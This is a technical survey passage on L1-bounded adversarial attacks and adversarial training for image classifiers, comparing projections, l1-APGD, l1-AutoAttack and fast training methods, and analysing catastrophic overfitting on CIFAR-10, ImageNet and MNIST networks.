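Croce and Hein's Lemma 2.1 compares the two methods in general. Write P(u) for the exact projection and A(u) for projecting and then clipping. Then for every proposed point u,

‖P(u) − x‖₁ ≥ ‖A(u) − x‖₁

so the exact projection never makes a smaller change. It makes a strictly larger one if the proposed change exceeds the radius, the ordinary L1 projection leaves the pixel range, and the exact projection spends the whole budget. The reason is simple in that case: the ordinary projection spends exactly ε, and clipping then takes some of it away. The lemma also covers images with so little room that even the exact projection has budget left over. There the inequality is strict if the step proposes a new value within the pixel range for at least one pixel.

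In these formulas, the exact λ is never larger than the ordinary one, so every entry moves at least as far under the exact projection as under the ordinary projection. If all the changes follow the gradient's signs, the linear approximation of the loss also rises at least as much. A real network's loss isn't linear, so a higher loss is likely but not guaranteed.

Clipping biases an attack towards the interior of the L1 ball. The attack can still reach every allowed image, because clipping leaves allowed images unchanged, although Croce and Hein describe part of the threat set as hidden from attacks that clip. They measured the bias by adding steps of length ε to random images, varying the number of entries changed, and projecting the results both ways. The exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball. Clipping gave points far inside it when the steps changed fewer than about 50 entries.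 SLIDE falls in this range, since its steps change 31 entries.

Croce and Hein ran SLIDE, Maini and colleagues' attack and l1-APGD with each projection on two CIFAR-10 networks. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered the robust accuracy in almost every case, but only slightly for the two older attacks and much more for l1-APGD. The projection therefore explains only a small part of why SLIDE was weak. One likely reason the exact projection helped SLIDE so little is that SLIDE's steps are short. It moves each selected entry by about 0.1, so few entries overshoot the pixel range by much, whereas a step of length 12 spread over 25 entries moves each by almost 0.5.

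Clipping can greatly weaken an attack when the range is tight. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a third limit of 16/255 on the change to any single entry. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network at an L1 radius of 4, l1-APGD fooled the network on 92.2% of images when it projected exactly onto all three limits at every step, but on only 46.7% when it ran without the third limit and the finished image was clipped. For another attack, FMN, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. Clipping only at the end is a harsher test than the older attacks faced, because they clipped at every step and could use the lost budget in later steps.

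### How l1-APGD chooses its steps

l1-APGD takes steps of the same form as SLIDE, but it adjusts the number of entries changed and the step length during the run, based on the search's progress.

The first steps of l1-APGD change a fifth of all entries, or 614 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. This is about twenty times as many as SLIDE changes, and far more than the steepest step under the L1 and pixel limits would change. Croce and Hein chose this to explore the allowed region quickly.

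The attack then recalculates how many entries each step changes after every 4% of the iteration budget, or every four steps in a run of 100. It counts the entries in which the best point so far differs from the original image and divides by 1.5. If the best point differs in 300 entries, the next steps each change 200. The steps are therefore always sparser than the best change found so far. Although the rule is not based on the steepest step, Croce and Hein observed that by the end of a run the steps changed about 2ε entries on average, close to the number their theory gives, though the figure varied between networks.

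The step length starts at ε, the full radius. At each check there are two possibilities:

1. If the number of entries to move has dropped by more than 5% since the last check, the attack sets the step length back to ε and resumes from the best point found so far.
2. Otherwise, it divides the step length by 1.5, but never goes below ε/10.

At radius 12, if the entry count stays level throughout a run, the step length shrinks from 12 to 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4, 1.6 and finally 1.2. A level count suggests that the search is overshooting a nearby peak, so shorter steps should help. A falling count means that the new, sparser steps can reach parts of the threat set that the denser ones couldn't, so it is worth searching again with long steps.

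The full version of the attack also searches beyond the threat set at first. It spends the first 30% of its iterations in an L1 ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the last 40% in one of radius ε, always within the pixel range. Between phases, it projects the current result onto the next, smaller set and continues from there.

Croce and Hein give a geometric reason for using 60 of the 100 steps to search for changes that exceed the L1 budget. The points of highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the threat set, where most pixels keep their original values and the L1 budget is fully used. An attack confined to the set has to move along its surface to find them. In a larger ball the same points are in the interior, so the attack can approach them more freely. In their tests on the same two networks, the three-phase version improved on the one-phase version,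 and a few steps in the final phase were enough to overtake the other attacks.

All these constants are the same for every network, so an evaluator only has to choose the number of iterations. Because the schedule scales with that number, a short run also becomes sparse sooner. Croce and Hein tested the one-phase version on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at radius 12, using a network trained against L1 attacks and one that Rice and colleagues had trained against L2 attacks. On both networks, 25 iterations of l1-APGD reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy than 100 iterations of SLIDE or of Maini and colleagues' attack. The older attacks had mostly stopped improving well before the end, so more iterations would probably not have helped.

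### Equal budgets on twelve networks

The wider comparison covered twelve CIFAR-10 networks, again at radius 12 with 1,000 test images. SLIDE and the three-phase version of l1-APGD each ran for 100 iterations, alongside several stronger and mostly slower attacks. EAD, the optimisation attack from 2018, ran nine times as many iterations because it has to tune a setting of its own. B&B, published by Brendel and colleagues in 2019, starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The last column shows an L1 version of the gradient-free Square Attack with 5,000 queries. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four of the twelve networks.

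| Network | Trained against | EAD | SLIDE | B&B | l1-APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | L∞, L2 and L1 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 63.5 |
| Rice and colleagues | L2 | 37.7 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 27.1 | 50.3 |
| Xu and Yang | L∞ | 20.1 | 18.2 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 32.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | L∞ | 44.9 | 33.3 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 20.2 |

l1-APGD was the strongest attack on eleven of the twelve networks. It led the next-best attack by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the four whose training included L1 attacks, and by 3.8 to 5.3 points on the other seven. The smallest lead is five images out of 1,000, so speed is part of the reason to prefer l1-APGD to B&B on L1-trained networks. l1-APGD took 27 seconds and B&B took 149. On ImageNet, whose images are larger, l1-APGD took four minutes and B&B took about an hour.

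l1-APGD's lead over SLIDE is more secure. It was 5.2 points on Rice and colleagues' network. Even when Croce and Hein picked the best of five SLIDE densities separately for each network, l1-APGD was stronger on eleven of the twelve. With the same budget, it also beat SLIDE on the four most robust networks at radius 16, on two CIFAR-100 networks, and on two ImageNet networks at radius 60.

SLIDE had already beaten PGD that uses the one-entry step, so these results further weaken the universality claim under L1. SLIDE and l1-APGD use the same gradients, the same or a similar loss function, and nearly the same form of step. They differ in the projection and the step schedule, and these differences changed robust accuracy by five or more points on most of the networks.

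### l1-AutoAttack and its gradient-free member

The exception among the twelve was Xiao and colleagues' network, which has layers that keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero. Small changes to the image can switch activations on and off, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradients are unreliable. B&B only reduced this network's accuracy from 79.4% on unaltered images to 72.6%, while Square Attack, which doesn't rely on gradients, reduced it to 20.2%.

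Croce and Hein therefore included a gradient-free attack in l1-AutoAttack, their L1 counterpart to AutoAttack. Its four members are:

- l1-APGD with the cross-entropy loss, five runs of 100 iterations from random starting points;
- l1-APGD with a loss that compares the score of the correct class with that of a chosen wrong class, also five runs of 100;
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, with nine runs of 100 iterations aimed at different wrong classes;
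- the L1 version of Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Square Attack also needed the exact projection. Its existing versions for L2 and L∞ propose a change on the surface of the ball and clip it to the pixel range. This worked badly under an L1 limit, so the L1 version triples the proposed change and then projects it exactly onto the threat set, which makes the change sparser and the attack stronger. On Rice and colleagues' network it lowered accuracy to 50.3%, compared with 70.5% for the gradient-free Pointwise Attack, and it beat Pointwise Attack on all twelve networks. Tramèr and Boneh, and also Maini and colleagues, had used Pointwise Attack to check their L1 results for gradient masking, so those checks were weaker than they could have been.

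On Xiao and colleagues' network, accuracy was 27.2% under the two versions of l1-APGD together and 16.9% under the full suite. On each of the other eleven networks, adding FAB and Square Attack to l1-APGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This is evidence that gradient attacks miss little on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but only mild evidence, because Square Attack alone is much weaker than l1-APGD on these networks and may miss the same adversarial examples.

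### The revised L1 figures

Five of the twelve networks came with published L1 accuracies, which allows a direct comparison. Maini and colleagues trained two of them, AVG on the results of separate L∞, L2 and L1 attacks on every image, and MSD on a single attack that tries a step in each of the three norms and keeps the most harmful one. Madaan and colleagues also trained their network against all three. Xu and Yang's network and Kim and colleagues' network were trained only against L∞ attacks, so their published L1 figures measure robustness to a type of perturbation that was not used in training. All figures are for radius 12.

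| Network | Trained against | Published | SLIDE, ten restarts | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | L∞, L2 and L1 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | L∞, L2 and L1 | 54.0 | 52.3 | 46.8 |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | L∞, L2 and L1 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 46.5 |
| Xu and Yang | L∞ | 59.63 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Kim and colleagues (retrained copy) | L∞ | 81.18 | 19.9 | 15.1 |

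The two largest drops need careful interpretation because Kim and colleagues could not share their original networks for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained a new one with the published code. Their network matched the original's robust accuracy under the original test but not its accuracy on unaltered images. The 81.18% and the 15.1% therefore come from different networks, although the 66-point gap is too large for this to explain much of it.

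SLIDE, which dates from 2019 and predates both networks, already reduces their accuracy to 13.9% and 19.9% with ten restarts. Most of the drop therefore came from running any competent L1 attack, and the newer attacks added only another five or six points.

On the three networks with L1 training, SLIDE roughly agrees with the published figures. Maini and colleagues had tested carefully by the standards of the time, combining their own L1 version of PGD with two gradient-free attacks and giving each ten restarts. But the gradient-free attacks added almost nothing. On the AVG network, accuracy was 54.0% under PGD alone and under all three attacks together. On the MSD network, adding the other two attacks lowered it only from 53.4% to 53.0%. The published figures were in effect the result of a single attack, and ten restarts did not uncover the seven percentage points it missed. The restart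 experiment behind the universality claim has the same weakness.

The revision also affects that paper's main result, the MSD network's 47.0% accuracy against all three kinds of perturbation. Accuracy against all three can't exceed accuracy against any one of them, so an L1 accuracy of 46.5% limits the combined figure to at most 46.5%. The two tests may not match exactly, as the network scored 81.1% on unaltered images in the original test and 82.1% in the later one.

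### Where other attacks did slightly better

As a tougher comparison, Croce and Hein combined five attacks that are not in l1-AutoAttack: EAD, SLIDE, B&B, Pointwise Attack and ALMA (2020). They counted a network as failing on an image if any of the five succeeded. Using less than half the total computation of these five, l1-AutoAttack did as well or better on eight of the twelve networks at radius 12. On the other four it was behind by 0.1 to 0.7 points, with the largest gap on Xu and Yang's network (7.6% robust accuracy against 6.9%). At radius 8 it was never behind.

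B&B alone beat the full suite on only one CIFAR-10 network, where it reduced robust accuracy to 59.9%, against 60.3% for the suite. Croce and Hein had trained this network with l1-APGD, and they suspect that the training made it slightly better at resisting that attack. B&B was also ahead by 0.2 points on an ImageNet network trained against L2 attacks. The differences are only a few images, but they mean that even the revised figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

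### Tests and attacks since 2021

Later work has mostly tested, extended and combined these attacks, and l1-APGD remains a standard choice for L1. Liang and colleagues compared it with a general-purpose solver for constrained problems, which runs until its solution meets set quality criteria instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps. At an L1 radius of 12, l1-APGD left a CIFAR-10 network with 0.00% accuracy and the solver left it with 0.01%. The solver had almost no room to do better, so this test gives little evidence about how the two compare on more robust networks.

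The choice of loss mattered more in that experiment than the choice of algorithm. With cross-entropy, accuracy was 17.93% under the solver's attack and 0.97% under Auto-PGD. Both attacks lowered accuracy further with a margin loss, which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes.

*AttackBench* (2024) ranked 102 implementations of gradient attacks across four norms. It found that Auto-PGD was competitive with PDPGD and that no attack scored 100% on its measure of optimality, which is a reason to run several together. Duhme and colleagues studied the norms between L1 and L2. They used l1-APGD for L1 and an adaptive Frank–Wolfe attack, which stays within the pixel range without projection, for the rest. The Frank–Wolfe attack doesn't work for L1 itself, so they approximated L1 with a norm of order 1.01. They chose each radius so that accuracy fell to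 a third of its normal value, so their results compare how sparse and smooth the changes are and don't show which attack is stronger.

Shirian and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a single run of l1-APGD can miss many adversarial examples. They ran three attacks once each against an undefended vision transformer, using 800 ImageNet images and an L1 radius of 20. l1-APGD fooled the model on 63.5% of the images, SLIDE on 71.1%, and FMN, a 2021 gradient attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the model, on 76.0%. SLIDE did better than l1-APGD here, the reverse of their order in the CIFAR-10 tests.

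They then repeated the l1-APGD run with no entry allowed to change by more than 32/255. This shrinks the threat set, so the worst case cannot get worse, yet the success rate rose to 78.8%. Every change found under the tighter limit was also allowed in the first run, so that run must have missed harmful changes on at least 15% of the images. A plausible explanation is that l1-APGD's changes had become too sparse too early for images with some 150,000 entries, and the extra limit forces the attack to spread them over more entries.

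Restarts recover part of the loss. On 700 images and a different ImageNet network, ResNet-50, running l1-APGD five times instead of once raised its success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%. A single run with entries limited to 64/255 reached 92.7%, slightly more than the five runs without that limit.

Networks with some L1 robustness show smaller differences. On Maini and colleagues' MSD network at radius 4, SLIDE fooled the network on 12.8% of the images it normally classifies correctly, and l1-APGD did so on 12.1%. SLIDE used a margin loss in these tests, which may be the reason. Shirian and colleagues report a result for the full l1-AutoAttack suite only on an undefended CIFAR-10 network at the same radius. The suite succeeded on 98.5% of 1,000 images, while a single run of l1-APGD succeeded on 96.2% and FMN on 95.7%.

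## Networks that learned to resist only the weak L1 attack they were trained on

Training a network on a weak attack can make it resist that attack but few others. Between 2019 and 2021, four groups saw some version of this when they trained CIFAR-10 networks against L1 attacks. In the clearest case, a network kept 69% accuracy under the attack used in training but only 8% under a different attack with the same L1 radius.

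### Training on part of the threat set

Suppose the threat set contains only two changes, A and B. One network has a loss of 1 on each. Another has a loss of 0.1 on A and 5 on B, so its worst-case loss is five times higher. If the training attack always returns A, training favours the second network, because its training loss is 0.1 and the first network's is 1.

Gradient descent would reach the second network in small steps, each of which lowers the training loss. Suppose one weight t runs from 0 (the first network) to 1 (the second), and the loss is 1 − 0.9t on A and 1 + 4t on B. Each increase of 0.1 in t then lowers the loss on A by 0.09 but raises the worst-case loss by 0.4.

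Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for training on attacked images, rules this out for an attack that finds the true maximum. If δ* is the single change in S with the highest loss, then

∇θ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A tiny change in the weights can't alter which point has the highest loss, so the maximum rises and falls with the loss at δ*. At t = 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.55 at A and 3 at B. The slope of the maximum is therefore B's slope, +4, and the trainer should reduce t. If it followed the slope at A, −0.9, it would increase t instead.

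Maini and colleagues observe that adversarial training still seems to work, at least against the type of perturbation used in training, even though real attacks don't find the exact maximum. Their own L1-trained network was an exception.

Training can push t back towards 0 even if the attack doesn't find B every time. If the attack returns B on a share p of its runs and A on the rest, the average training loss is 1 + (4.9p − 0.9)t, which rises with t once p exceeds about 0.18, so finding B in one run out of five is enough. In a real network p isn't fixed, because the weights also shape the gradients that might lead the attack to B. If training makes B harder to find while the loss at B grows, p can drop below the threshold and keep dropping. That may be one reason why such failures can be abrupt.

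### A CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 PGD

Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, for 50 epochs at radius 12 against their version of L1 PGD, which changes 5 to 20 entries at each step. They tested the network on 1,000 images with several attacks and gave each L1 attack ten restarts.

The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of three of their other networks, all at an L1 radius of 12. The "salt and pepper" attack sets randomly chosen values to black or white. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if no L1 attack succeeded.

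| Trained against | Unaltered images | L1 PGD | Salt and pepper | Pointwise Attack | All L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73.3 | 69.1 | 35.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 49.2 | 74.2 | 62.4 | 46.6 |
| L∞ | 83.3 | 16.5 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 16.0 |
| L∞, L2 and L1 (MSD) | 81.1 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 53.0 |

On the other three networks, L1 PGD is the strongest of the attacks by 13 points or more. On the L1-trained network it is by far the weakest, and even random black and white specks do more harm. A search that follows gradients should do more harm than random noise, so when it does less, gradient masking is the likely cause.

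The L1-trained network is also the least robust of the four to L1 attacks. The L2-trained network kept 46.6% accuracy under L1 attack, although its training included no L1 attacks. That figure is probably too high, since l1-AutoAttack later reduced other L2-trained networks to between 24% and 31%, but even 24% is three times the L1-trained network's accuracy under attack. Training against L1 PGD also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 8 to 17 points compared with the other three networks.

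The failure extended to other norms. At an L∞ radius of 0.03, the network's accuracy was 29.8% under the group's own PGD and 0.6% under the PGD in Foolbox, a public library of attacks. At an L2 radius of 0.5, it was 28.9% under their own PGD and 0.1% under DDN, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest L2 change needed to fool the network. On the L2-trained network, accuracies under the same two L2 attacks were within two percentage points of each other.

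These L2 changes can exceed an L1 limit of 12, because an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values has an L1 norm of almost 28. They therefore provide little direct evidence about L1 robustness, but they do suggest that the network's gradients still carried useful information that a different gradient-based search could have used.

### The Pointwise Attack

The attack that exposed the network is simple and uses no gradients. Schott and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for L0 limits, which cap the number of changed values. It needs only the network's final decision on each picture:

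1. Add salt-and-pepper noise to the image, in growing amounts, until the network misclassifies it.
2. Go through the changed values one at a time and reset each to its original value. If the network is still wrong, keep the reset. If it is right again, undo the reset.
3. Repeat until no single reset leaves the image misclassified.

For example, the noise might change 200 values, and the resets might then restore all but 15. Setting a value to black or white changes it by 0.5 on average, so the remaining 15 changes would add up to roughly 7.5. That is within an L1 radius of 12, so the attack counts as a success. A change to at most 12 values always fits within that radius, because no value can move by more than 1. An attack made for L0 limits can therefore serve as a test under an L1 limit.

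The Pointwise Attack is greedy, so it can get stuck with more changes than it needs, and a different starting point may give a better result. Maini and colleagues found that restarts made gradient-free attacks considerably more successful. Even with ten restarts, the Pointwise Attack is normally a weak L1 attack. The L2-trained network kept 62.4% accuracy against it, 13 points more than against PGD. The attack also doesn't use the best L1 step or the exact projection within the pixel range.

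A weak attack reduced accuracy from 69.1% to 8.4%, so harmful changes were plentiful and easy to find even without the later improvements in L1 attacks. Maini and colleagues reported the result themselves in 2020, a year before l1-APGD appeared, and noted that the network's resistance to L1 PGD did not seem to transfer to other attacks.

This also shows how much the choice of a second attack matters. The Pointwise Attack revealed the collapse here but added almost nothing on the MSD network. A gradient-free attack can reveal a collapse without being strong enough to measure robustness accurately.

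### An L1-trained network that held up

A year earlier, Tramèr and Boneh had trained a CIFAR-10 network against L1 attacks with a much better result. They used SLIDE with a radius of 2000/255, or about 7.84. The network classified 90.8% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 66.6% under SLIDE with 100 steps and 20 restarts, 84.7% under the Pointwise Attack, and 66.2% under all the L1 attacks they tried. The gradient attacks were stronger than the Pointwise Attack, as expected when a network isn't masking its gradients.

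It also kept 53.4% accuracy under L∞ PGD at a radius of 4/255, although it was not trained on L∞ attacks. Maini and colleagues' L1-trained network kept 0.2% accuracy under L∞ attacks, though at a radius about twice as large.

Tramèr and Boneh nearly had the same failure when SLIDE changed a fixed share of the entries, and avoided it by choosing the share at random for each attack. They also found that an attack with ten steps was too weak for training, so they used twenty.

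Maini and colleagues also drew the number of entries at random, but their network still failed. Their range of 5 to 20 entries was much sparser than Tramèr and Boneh's 15 to 614. It was also narrower, with an upper end 4 times the lower end instead of about 40 times. If Tramèr and Boneh drew uniformly from their range, fewer than 1% of their training attacks changed 20 or fewer entries per step.

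The two methods also differ in when they draw the sparsity. Tramèr and Boneh draw once per attack and keep the value for all twenty steps, so some finished changes come from very sparse steps and others from dense ones. Maini and colleagues draw again at every step, and over 50 steps the draws average out. A run makes about 625 single-entry moves (50 × 12.5), with a standard deviation of about 33, so the finished changes that the network trains on probably have much the same sparsity.

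Maini and colleagues also used a 50% larger radius, while Tramèr and Boneh used a wide ResNet with about four times as many parameters and trained it for 205 epochs instead of 50. Any of these differences could have helped, so the comparison can't prove that the range of sparsity was the cause. Tramèr and Boneh's own comparison of constant and random shares is better evidence, although they give no accuracies for the runs that failed.

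Tramèr and Boneh's 66.2%, from 2019, is also an upper bound. Croce and Hein did not test this network with l1-AutoAttack. On an L1-trained network of their own, at radius 12, SLIDE overestimated accuracy by about six points. Even with an error that large, Tramèr and Boneh's network would still be far more robust than Maini and colleagues'.

### Watching the collapse during training

Croce and Hein observed the failure while training CIFAR-10 networks at radius 12 with ten steps of SLIDE, moving the default 1% of entries. They tracked accuracy for 30 epochs under both the training attack and l1-APGD with 100 iterations.

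At first the network became more resistant to both SLIDE and l1-APGD. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell close to zero, while it continued to resist SLIDE. The network had overfitted to SLIDE rather than to the training images, since the drop appeared on training and test images alike. Monitoring the run with SLIDE alone would not have revealed the drop.

This is catastrophic overfitting, which researchers had mostly studied in L∞ training with single-step attacks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) traces it, in that setting, to networks whose loss becomes sharply non-linear close to the original image, so that one long step along the initial gradient misses the harmful changes. Even a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters can develop it. Multi-step attacks recompute the gradient along the way and have been safer under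 L∞, but under L1 the collapse occurred with ten steps. Maini and colleagues' attack used fifty, but they don't report accuracies during training, so their network may have failed gradually.

Liu and colleagues reported a milder case in 2020. According to Croce and Hein, Liu and colleagues' L1-trained network was less than half as accurate under B&B, the attack that moves along the decision boundary, as it was under L1 PGD.

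The SLIDE run is a counterexample to the part of the universality claim that concerns training. SLIDE and l1-APGD are both first-order attacks, yet training on SLIDE gave almost no protection against l1-APGD. Some of the gap may come from the number of iterations, 10 for SLIDE and 100 for l1-APGD, and a longer SLIDE run might also have exposed the network's weakness. That would make SLIDE an adequate test, but it would not help when training is limited to ten steps per image.

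Two changes prevented the collapse. The first let SLIDE change 5% of the entries at each step instead of 1%, or about 154 values instead of 31. The resulting network was only about 50% robust. Croce and Hein attribute the limited robustness to the weaker training attack, since denser steps weakened SLIDE on most of the networks they tested.

Training with l1-APGD instead of SLIDE worked better. A ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs with the one-phase version, using ten steps and starting at 5% of the entries, classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly and 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack. Against the five attacks from outside that suite together, none of which was used in training, the network classified 59.7% correctly. The best earlier network tested, which Madaan and colleagues had trained against all three norms, scored 51.8% against the same five.

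The gain came from some combination of the exact projection, the longer steps and the changing number of entries. Extra computation doesn't explain it, because ten steps of l1-APGD take about as much computation as ten steps of SLIDE. Croce and Hein did not train networks with only one of these three changes, and they list why l1-APGD avoids the failure as a question for future work.

### Sparsity and variety as explanations

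Croce and Hein say they have no final explanation. They hypothesize that ordinary L1 PGD produces changes of about the same sparsity every time, so training never explores the whole threat set. In a ten-step run, l1-APGD instead recalculates how many entries to change in each image after every step.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, attribute the problem to the sparsity of the training attacks. Earlier L1 training attacks all pick the K entries with the largest gradients and move each by the same amount. They argue that this strongly biases the attack towards sparse changes, which the network can learn to resist while staying vulnerable to denser ones. They also find that L1 training is more prone to catastrophic overfitting than L2 or L∞ training, and they link this to the same top-K steps.

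The two accounts make different predictions about some of the runs described so far.

| Trained by | Entries moved per step | Steps | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | constant share | not given | 7.84 | overfitted to the attack |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 15 to 614, drawn once per attack | 20 | 7.84 | 66.2% under all L1 attacks tried |
| Maini and colleagues | 5 to 20, drawn at every step | 50 | 12 | 7.9% under all L1 attacks tried |
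| Croce and Hein | 31 | 10 | 12 | near 0% under l1-APGD |
| Croce and Hein | 154 | 10 | 12 | about 50% |
| Croce and Hein | 154 at first, then adaptive | 10 | 12 | 59.7% under five other attacks |

The variety hypothesis doesn't easily explain the run with 154 entries. That run used a constant number of entries, as the run with 31 did, but it didn't collapse. Density alone seems to have made the difference, as Jiang and colleagues' account predicts. The variety hypothesis could still hold if denser steps lead to more varied results after projection, with the projection cancelling different numbers of small changes on different images. Nobody has reported how much the results varied after projection in these runs.

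Variety explains the failure of Maini and colleagues' network better than sparsity does. The network failed against the Pointwise Attack, whose changes are very sparse. An L1 budget of 12 allows only about two dozen values to be set to black or white. The training attack moved values by 0.05 to 0.2 at a time, so its finished changes were probably spread over more values than that. If so, the network was vulnerable to changes sparser than the ones it had trained on, and the problem was that its training covered only a narrow range of sparsity, with gaps on either side.

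Both may well matter. In the two-change example, the outcome depends on how often the training attack lands near the harmful changes, and an attack can miss them by being too sparse, too dense or too uniform. An experiment that kept the average density constant and varied only its spread would help separate the two explanations.

Training on attacks in other norms can also make up for a weak L1 attack. Maini and colleagues trained their AVG network on the same L1 attack alongside L2 and L∞ attacks, and that network didn't collapse, keeping 77.0% accuracy under the Pointwise Attack. L2 and L∞ attacks don't respect the L1 limit, but their dense changes may raise the loss at points the L1 attack never reaches, and so train the network to defend those points too.

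When L1 training works on its own, adding other attacks to the training lowers accuracy under L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained two networks against L1 and L∞ attacks together, one on both attacks for every image and the other on only the more harmful attack for each image. Their accuracies under L1 attacks were 60.8% and 62.5%, compared with 66.2% for the network trained on L1 attacks alone. So when a network trained against several norms beats an L1-trained one on L1 attacks, as in Maini and colleagues' results, the first thing to suspect is that the L1 training failed.

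The gradient itself may play a part. In L∞ training, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) found that catastrophic overfitting begins at the same time as sharp shifts in how concentrated the gradient is, meaning how few entries hold most of it. A top-K step would be especially vulnerable to such shifts because it ignores every entry outside the K largest. However, the paper's finding is only a correlation, and it comes from a different norm.

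### Fast-EG-l1

If top-K steps cause the trouble, training without them should avoid it. Jiang and colleagues built a single-step method, Fast-EG-l1, to do this. It moves along the gradient itself, as an L2 attack would, and then projects onto an L1 ball:

δ ← Π( δ + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ )

The step has a Euclidean length of α = √ε, and Π projects onto an L1 ball of radius 2ε, twice the radius used in testing. No allowed change can have a Euclidean length above √ε, which is about 3.46 at radius 12. This is because no value can change by more than 1, so the sum of the squared changes is at most the sum of the absolute changes.

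For a gradient of (5, 4, 4, 4, 1), a Euclidean step of length 1 is about (0.58, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.12), with an L1 norm of 2.09. Projecting it onto an L1 ball of radius 1 subtracts about 0.24 from each of the first four entries and sets the last to zero, which leaves (0.34, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0). The gradient determines how many entries move, and the entry with the largest gradient moves furthest. A top-K step would move K entries by the same amount, and the trainer would have to choose K in advance.

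On a full CIFAR-10 image, the attack changes many entries at once. If the 3,072 gradient entries followed a bell curve, a step of length 3.46 from the original image would have an L1 norm of about 150, and projecting it onto radius 24 would leave about 770 entries changed, by 0.03 each on average. Real gradients are usually more concentrated, so the number of changed entries is probably lower, but it should still be well above the 31 that a default SLIDE step changes.

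Jiang and colleagues compared networks under AutoAttack at the test radius and reported training times for CIFAR-10. Most of the other methods are also fast. FGSM-RS takes one step from a random start, and N-FGSM adds noise first and skips the projection. GradAlign, the remedy proposed for L∞ in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, penalises the network when gradients at nearby points differ. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class version of ImageNet.

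| Training method | CIFAR-10, radius 12 (%) | CIFAR-10 training (hours) | CIFAR-100, radius 6 (%) | ImageNet-100, radius 72 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 55.77 | 2.58 | 42.18 | – |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27 | 0.67 | 38.03 | 46.74 |
| NuAT | 48.35 | 1.01 | 36.46 | 45.82 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21 | 0.65 | 35.79 | 30.28 |
| GradAlign | 36.38 | 1.52 | 33.19 | – |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29 | 0.76 | 33.23 | 36.64 |

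GradAlign was meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and under L∞ it made single-step training work at larger radii. Under L1 it did no better than FGSM-RS and took twice as long, so a remedy that works for one norm evidently may not work for another. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations*, reached a similar conclusion for single-step L0 training, which collapses because the attack changes the wrong places in the image.

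Fast-EG-l1 was the most robust of the fast methods on all three datasets, and Jiang and colleagues report no catastrophic overfitting with it. This supports their account but doesn't rule out the variety hypothesis, because Fast-EG-l1 makes the training perturbations both denser and more varied. The number of entries that survive the projection depends on how concentrated the gradient is, so it differs from image to image.

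The larger training radius also accounts for much of the gain. With a training radius equal to the test radius of 12, the method reached 38.15% accuracy under attack, barely more than FGSM-RS. This rose to 48.85% at 1.5 times the test radius and 50.27% at twice the test radius, then fell to 48.10% at three times. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 69.70% at the test radius to 78.35% at 1.5 times.

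That last result is odd, because a harsher training attack normally lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Training at the smaller radius may have been unstable. By the bell-curve estimate, projection would keep about 435 entries at radius 12 and 770 at radius 24, so doubling the radius makes the changes denser as well as larger. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the Euclidean direction alone.

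Multi-step training with Auto-PGD still gave the most robust CIFAR-10 network in this comparison, 5.5 points ahead of Fast-EG-l1, but took almost four times as long. Its robust accuracy of 55.77% is lower than the 60.3% that Croce and Hein reported in 2021 for their own network trained with l1-APGD, so details of the training set-up also seem to change the result by several points. Training time matters more on larger images. Fast-EG-l1 took 22 hours on ImageNet-100, and Auto-PGD would have needed about 85 hours at the CIFAR-10 ratio.

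## Flat loss surfaces that hide L1 attacks on MNIST networks

On CIFAR-10, L1 attacks failed mostly because of how they used the gradient, and a gradient attack with better steps exposed the networks' weakness. Better steps don't help on some MNIST networks, because for most pixels the gradient doesn't indicate the larger changes that would fool the network.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the effect on an MNIST network they had trained against L∞ attacks. At an L1 radius of 10, the network kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but only 15.0% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. At an L2 radius of 2, it kept 78.1% under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack starts from an image the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, using only the network's predicted labels.

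### Thresholding filters

The cause lies in the network's first layer. It has 32 filters, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights that slides across the image, followed by a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their own L∞-trained networks of this design, they found only three of the 32 filters in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just rescales each pixel and subtracts a constant. Together with the ReLU, it becomes a thresholding filter:

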